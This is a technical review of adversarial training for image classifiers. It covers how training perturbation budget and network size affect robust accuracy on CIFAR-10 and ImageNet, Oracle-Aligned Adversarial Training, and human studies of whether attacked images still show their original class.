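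Results under AutoAttack support this idea less. Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s at 8/255 and 10/255 with several methods and tested them at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training scored 48.58% at the smaller training budget and 48.68% at the larger. A variant that stops the training attack early rose from 48.56% to 49.12%. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, fell from 49.87% to 48.89%. None of the three methods gained two points from overdesigning, although other settings changed too because they tuned most of the networks to about 80% clean accuracy.

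There is a theoretical argument for a margin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the following holds with high probability when there are enough training images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(z,z')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,z')\Big] \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\,\gamma}(\theta, D_n)$$

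The left side of the inequality is the average loss on new images under attacks of size ε. The right side is a worst-case loss computed from the n training images. It lets an adversary move the training data by ε + σ on average, then alter the resulting distribution by a further γ to allow for sampling error. The margin σ must be above zero, and shrinking it weakens the guarantee. They infer that robustness at ε typically needs a larger budget in training. However, because the inequality is only an upper bound, it shows that a low loss at the larger budget is enough for robustness at ε, but not that it is necessary or how large the margin should be in practice.

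### Why the curves cross

The ResNet-152 with feature denoising also scores lower than the ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-152 at small budgets, overtaking it between 4/255 and 8/255. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it is 5.4 points behind on clean images, and at 4/255 it scores slightly below even the smaller ResNet-101. Its design and training attack also differ, so its larger training budget may not explain the whole difference.

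Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unattacked images. It trains the network to give the same label everywhere within the budget around each training image. If the budget is large, the regions around images of different classes overlap, and no classifier can give both labels in the overlap. They show a CIFAR-10 bird with pictures of deer within 8/255 of it. A network that labels that whole region "bird" will misclassify some real deer, even with no attack. Other images are so far from any other class that training could safely use a much larger budget for them.

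If perturbations within the budget can turn images from two classes into the same input, a larger network cannot help, because no network can give that input both labels. Enlarging the model can help only when the classes are separable at that budget but the boundary between them is complex.

Their remedy gives every training image its own budget. The trainer attacks the image at slightly more than its current budget. If the network still labels the image correctly, the budget goes up by a small step. If not, the trainer attacks at the current budget and lowers it by a step if that attack also succeeds. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-32-10 from 86.85% to 91.34%, and its accuracy under PGD-1000 at 8/255 from 44.84% to 46.54%.

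### Three ResNets trained at 16/255

Balaji and colleagues also trained three sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, both with a fixed budget of 16/255 and with adaptive budgets. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images and under PGD-1000 at four test budgets.

| Network | Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | fixed | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
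| ResNet-101 | fixed | 55.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-152 | fixed | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-50 | adaptive | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |
| ResNet-101 | adaptive | 65.3 | 63.8 | 56.6 | 41.5 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-152 | adaptive | 67.4 | 66.0 | 59.3 | 45.0 | 27.9 |

With the fixed budget, the larger network is more accurate in every column. ResNet-152's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks steadily, from 6.3 points on clean images to 4.6 at 16/255. All three networks keep between 70% and 71% of their clean accuracy at 16/255, so increasing size raises accuracy without noticeably reducing the proportion lost to the perturbation.

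Larger models lose less clean accuracy when trained at such a large budget. Compared with ordinary training on clean images, training at the fixed budget lowers clean accuracy by 24.8 points for ResNet-50, 21.7 for ResNet-101 and 20.3 for ResNet-152.

The choice of training budget affects accuracy more than model size does, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the attack budget. The ResNet-50 trained with adaptive budgets matches the ResNet-152 trained with a fixed one at 8/255, but is 5.5 points better on clean images and 17.7 points worse at 16/255. For all three model sizes, the curves for adaptive and fixed budgets cross between 8/255 and 12/255.

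These results don't show how the fixed-budget models handle perturbations larger than those they trained on, because the largest test budget equals the fixed training budget. The attacks are also easy to withstand, because each targets a single random class. At 4/255, they lowered the accuracy of the fixed-budget ResNet-152 by half a point. AutoAttack at the same budget lowered the accuracy of the denoising ResNet-152, which may have trained against similar attacks, by 26 points. A full AutoAttack test would probably lower every figure by a wide margin and could change the gaps between model sizes.

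### When training at a large budget fails

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* reports that, on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-50 from random weights stalled at large budgets. The loss on attacked images stayed high even for the training set, so the network was failing to learn at all rather than generalising poorly. Other architectures, optimisers, learning rates and random starts made little difference.

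Five more passes at 16/255 were enough when training started from a network already trained at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD at 16/255 was then 32%, compared with 18% for a baseline trained only at 8/255, while clean accuracy was 75%, compared with 87%. Jumping straight to 32/255 worked badly, with accuracy of 16% at that budget, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and clean accuracy fell to 33%. Starting from a network trained on clean images did not help.

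To see why the starting point matters, they measured the loss along the straight line between the weights before and after training, θ₀ and θ₁:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

For MNIST networks trained from random weights, the loss along this line was bowl-shaped at small budgets but not at large ones, so gradient descent may have no downhill route to a good solution at large budgets. When training started from an adversarially trained network, the loss was close to bowl-shaped even at a large budget. The plot covers only one direction among millions, so it illustrates the explanation but does not prove it.

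Training directly at a larger budget does not always fail. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at 16/255 and got 26.7% accuracy at that budget under GAMA, a strong gradient attack, against 15.8% after training at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by 16 points to 64.9%. The warm start from 8/255 kept clean accuracy higher than direct training did, at 72.0%, but gave lower accuracy at 16/255, at 23.0%.

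With TRADES, training a ResNet-18 at a larger budget lowered its accuracy even at that budget. Under attack at 16/255, the model trained at 16/255 scored 10.1%, while the one trained at 8/255 scored 19.3%.

Training with fast attacks can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the attack used in training but not stronger ones. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast training methods on CIFAR-10. When trained at 8/255, all four reach between 42% and 49% accuracy under PGD-10. At 16/255, two still reach 27% and 29%, one falls to 9%, and one falls to zero while still classifying 75% of clean images correctly.

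### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues designed a method for training at 16/255 that avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy. They call it Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), where the "oracle" is a person looking at the image. They reason that some images attacked at 16/255 start to look like another class, so the model shouldn't be trained to assign the original label to all of them.

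The perturbation budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, the method resembles TRADES with AWP. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

- **Images that may have changed class:** The trainer attacks the image at a reference budget at least as large as 16/255, then shrinks the change to fit the current budget. The network's target for the shrunken version is a mixture of its own predictions on the clean image and on the fully attacked one.
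- **Images that should look unchanged:** The attack raises the classification loss but pays a penalty for visible change. The penalty uses LPIPS, a distance between images based on a network's internal features. The target is the prediction on the clean image.

The mixture in the first kind of step is

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$$

where f gives the predicted probabilities and δ̂ is the large change. For ResNet-18, α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the budget rises. Suppose the network gives a clean frog 90% "frog", and gives the heavily attacked version 30%. With α at 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. The network is allowed a little doubt where the picture has become ambiguous.

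Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from. The table gives percent accuracy for ResNet-18, using GAMA at both budgets.

| Version | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255, no mixture or LPIPS | 71.6 | 47.6 | 25.9 |
| Rising budget, no mixture or LPIPS | 77.2 | 50.5 | 24.9 |
| Full method | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 |

Gradually raising the budget alone recovers 5.5 points of clean accuracy and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by one point. Adding the mixture and the LPIPS penalty recovers another 3.1 points of clean accuracy and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by a further 2.2, so most of the benefit comes from the gradual schedule. Addepalli and colleagues accept the lower accuracy at 16/255 because they do not want the network to keep the original label on images that have changed class.

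They also report AutoAttack results for three network sizes. The baseline in the table below is AWP, trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for ResNet-18 and very probably for the other two networks.

| Network | Method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | Share kept from 8/255 to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.5 | 49.9 | 19.2 | 39% |
| ResNet-34 | AWP | 83.9 | 52.4 | 19.7 | 38% |
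| WRN-34-10 | AWP | 85.4 | 56.2 | 23.1 | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.2 | 50.9 | 22.1 | 43% |
| ResNet-34 | OA-AT | 84.1 | 53.2 | 22.0 | 41% |
| WRN-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.3 | 58.0 | 26.6 | 46% |

The AWP rows are one of the few AutoAttack comparisons of model sizes at twice the training budget. WRN-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, leads it by 6.3 points at 8/255 and 3.9 at 16/255, but keeps a slightly larger share of its accuracy at the larger budget than ResNet-18 does. ResNet-34, about twice the size of ResNet-18, leads it by 2.6 points at 8/255 and only 0.5 at 16/255, so it keeps a slightly smaller share than ResNet-18. These results are too inconsistent to establish a general effect of model size, and WRN-34-10 also trained for 200 passes over the data instead of 110.

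At 16/255, switching ResNet-18 from AWP to OA-AT adds 2.8 points of robust accuracy, and moving from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 under AWP adds 3.9. Doing both adds 7.3, so the two gains do not overlap here, although they did for Sridhar and colleagues. Only enlarging the network raises clean accuracy, by about 5 points with either method.

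## Whether attacked images still show their original class

Addepalli and colleagues built Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training on the premise that attacks at 16/255 change the class of some CIFAR-10 images. If they are right, the original labels of those images are wrong after the attack, in testing as well as in training. Tests still score the network against the original label, so if an attack turns a horse into something most people would call a dog and the network answers "dog", the test records an error.

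One argument against using robust accuracy at large budgets is that some recorded failures are not mistakes, because attacks on highly robust networks change what people see in the image while testers keep the original label. Nobody disputes that testers keep the label, but how often attacks change what people see is harder to establish. Even when an attack does change what people see, the network might still have failed on another attack that left the class intact.

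### Norms and labels

Keeping the original label is safe only if no change within the budget can alter the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest change that would make people see a different class in an image x with label y:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{human}}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

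Here O gives the label that people would choose, and ⊥ means that the image shows no recognisable class. If a network gives the same answer for every image within a budget larger than ε<sub>human</sub>(x), it is wrong about at least one of them, yet x still counts as a success in its robust accuracy.

The norm of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether an image still shows its original class. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same norm leaves the goldfinch recognizable.

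Tramèr and colleagues measured how often altering MNIST digits changes the class people see. They altered 100 digits automatically, using the closest digit of another class as a guide, and had 40 people label the results. At a budget of 0.3, at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for 21% of the digits. At 0.4, they did so for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the digits one of the researchers altered by hand. One network was mathematically proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. Scoring against the original labels can therefore hide a network's errors as well as count correct answers as errors.

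### People and attacks on robust networks

Attacks on ordinary networks rarely look like anything to a person, whereas attacks on adversarially trained networks often resemble another class. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a simplified classification problem. An ordinary classifier relies on many features that are only weakly correlated with the label, so an attack can change those without changing the object's appearance. Because a robust classifier doesn't use them, an attack has to change the features that really distinguish the classes.

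Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested such attacks on people. Online raters saw each ImageNet picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, attacks computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed about 90% of answers from the original category to another. Attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers. When an attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

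Random noise and short viewing times don't explain the result. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random noise of the same magnitude raised human error only from 11.6% to 13.4%. At a perturbation budget of 20, letting people look for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

However, the 90% figure does not apply to the usual ImageNet tests, which allow smaller changes. An ℓ2 budget of 30 is ten times the network's own training budget and, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6, and 16/255 allows only about 24. Fooling people also took roughly twice as large a change as fooling a second network trained in the same way, so many images that fool a network do not fool people.

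The attacks' effect on people did not increase steadily with the training budget. Attacks made with the network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 changed people's judgments more than those made with networks trained at 1 or 10. Attacks made with ℓ∞-trained networks were less effective at steering people towards a chosen category. All the networks were ResNet-50s, so the experiment did not test whether network size matters.

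### The human study at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the standard CIFAR-10 test, in which AutoAttack at 8/255 caused their best network, WRN-94-16, to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 images. Three members of the research team labelled all of these attacked images, marking their confidence as low or high, and also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

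The study called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or one rater chose it with high confidence, and invalid otherwise. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The others were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

| Result under AutoAttack | Images |
|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 |
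| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 |

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%:

$$\frac{7371}{10000 - 727} = 79.49\%$$

The three people chose the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4's accuracy on the attacked images was 44%. If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

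In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, people detected attacks at 8/255 fairly easily, but an obviously altered picture of a horse can still show a horse. A visible attack therefore doesn't by itself make an image invalid.

### How much the study establishes

The panel of three colleagues was small and not independent. Its members knew the dataset, knew the images were perturbed, and belonged to the group whose scaling predictions the result supports. Bartoldson et al. acknowledge the panel's size and have put some of the images in a public quiz. GPT-4, the fourth rater, was also imperfect. In a preliminary test, warning it about possible attacks in the prompt improved its performance by about 5%, which might have been enough for a few more images to count as valid.

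The validity rule excludes most lucky guesses, since four raters guessing at random among ten classes would give two or more correct answers only about 5% of the time. But the count of 727 depends on the number of raters. Each additional rater is another chance for one confident correct answer, so a larger panel using the same rule could only lower the count. Requiring a majority of raters to see the original class would raise it.

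The human error rate of 9.54% includes mistakes that the attack did not cause. The raters' accuracy on the clean versions works out at 85% or 89%, depending on whether "25% lower" means a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. They would therefore have misread about 300 to 400 of these small pictures without the attack, compared with about 950 with it.

A more basic problem is that an invalid image does not show that the network would withstand a valid change to the same original. AutoAttack searches for any change that produces a wrong answer and does not check whether the original class survives. Where it turned a horse into a dog, a different change within 8/255 might have fooled the network and left the horse intact. The study did not search for such changes. If none exist for any of the 727 images, the network withstands AutoAttack's valid changes on 80.98% of the test set. If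 they exist for all 727, its accuracy stays at 73.71%.

The claim that a recorded failure was not a mistake best fits the 284 deceptive images (2.8% of the test set), where most people saw the same class as the network. The raters did not check the 7,371 successes, which might include images that no longer showed their original class even though the network still gave them that label.

There is little evidence on this question from outside this study. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture where the audience saw two CIFAR-100 images attacked at 8/255 and picked a class for each from a short list. Most people labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. Two chosen images are too few to establish how often people make the same errors as the model.

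### Comparing large and small networks at 16/255

The problem can't shrink as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every class-changing image that a smaller one does. Attacks also tend to make bigger changes when the budget allows them. Addepalli and colleagues judge that CIFAR-10 images keep their class at 8/255, that some look partly changed at 16/255, and that many change class at 32/255. Their judgment about 8/255 conflicts with the 727 invalid images, perhaps because they looked at attacks on much less robust networks, where an attack may not need to change the image as much.

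Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they cite a 16/255 change that made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

The perturbation size at which the visible class changes also differs between images. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets, while high-contrast images kept their class even at large budgets. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives two CIFAR-10 examples with nearly equal ℓ2 changes. A ship changed by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse changed by 1.2 is still clearly a horse. Lowering the budget for the whole dataset would therefore exclude many changes that preserve the class along with those that alter it.

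Invalid images distort a comparison between network sizes if they are more common for one network than for the other. As an invented example, suppose a small network gets 20 of 100 attacked images right at 16/255 and a large one gets 24. If 16 images are invalid for each, removing them gives 23.8% and 28.6%, so the lead barely changes. If the attack on the large network instead produced 30 invalid images, its score would be 34.3% and its lead would more than double. Nobody has counted invalid images for two sizes of network at any budget. The list of 727 cannot provide these counts, since those images came from attacking one particular network.

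A partial check is to use attacks that tend to leave the image's original class intact. For this, Addepalli and colleagues prefer two gradient-free attacks, Square and RayS, at a budget of 16/255. The table shows WRN-34-10's lead over ResNet-18 under the two kinds of test.

| Training method | Lead under Square and RayS | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 3.7 points | 3.9 points |
| Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training | 5.8 points | 4.5 points |

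The larger network remains more accurate either way, so invalid images probably don't explain its lead. The size of the lead is less certain because Square and RayS are also weaker attacks, so their higher accuracies may partly reflect valid adversarial images they missed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained at larger budgets agreed less often with people on digits that had changed class. A high score at 16/255 may therefore include images on which the network kept a label that no longer applied. Training attacks can cause this directly. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training picture that looks like something between a horse and a dog after ten-step PGD but is still labeled "horse".

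### Robust networks do not simply see as people do

Two studies from 2026 suggest that even a highly robust network can misclassify attacked images that people still classify correctly, so its errors may not reliably identify the images whose class has changed.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions such images can vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they found about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the number of directions fell as robust accuracy rose, which suggests some movement towards human perception. But even the most robust networks confidently classified vast numbers of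 images that people would not recognise. The images showed signs of matching human perception only in the few classes with the fewest directions of variation.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that divided pairs of robust ImageNet networks. One network might confidently answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On the pictures built to divide it from another network, each of the four networks predicted individual choices about as well as a coin toss:

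| Predictor | Agreement with individual choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people | 85.0–86.8% |

The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. Individual scores could still differ, but none of the four networks stood out. In a simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries scored above 85%. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L did no better than ResNet-101, which has less than a quarter as many parameters.

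Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Agreement had no significant link with parameter count, but a modest link could easily go undetected in a sample of 17 networks with different training recipes.

The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so these results do not contradict the human study on CIFAR-10. They do mean that a large robust network's wrong answer is poor evidence that an attacked image has changed class, and a person has to look at the image to check.
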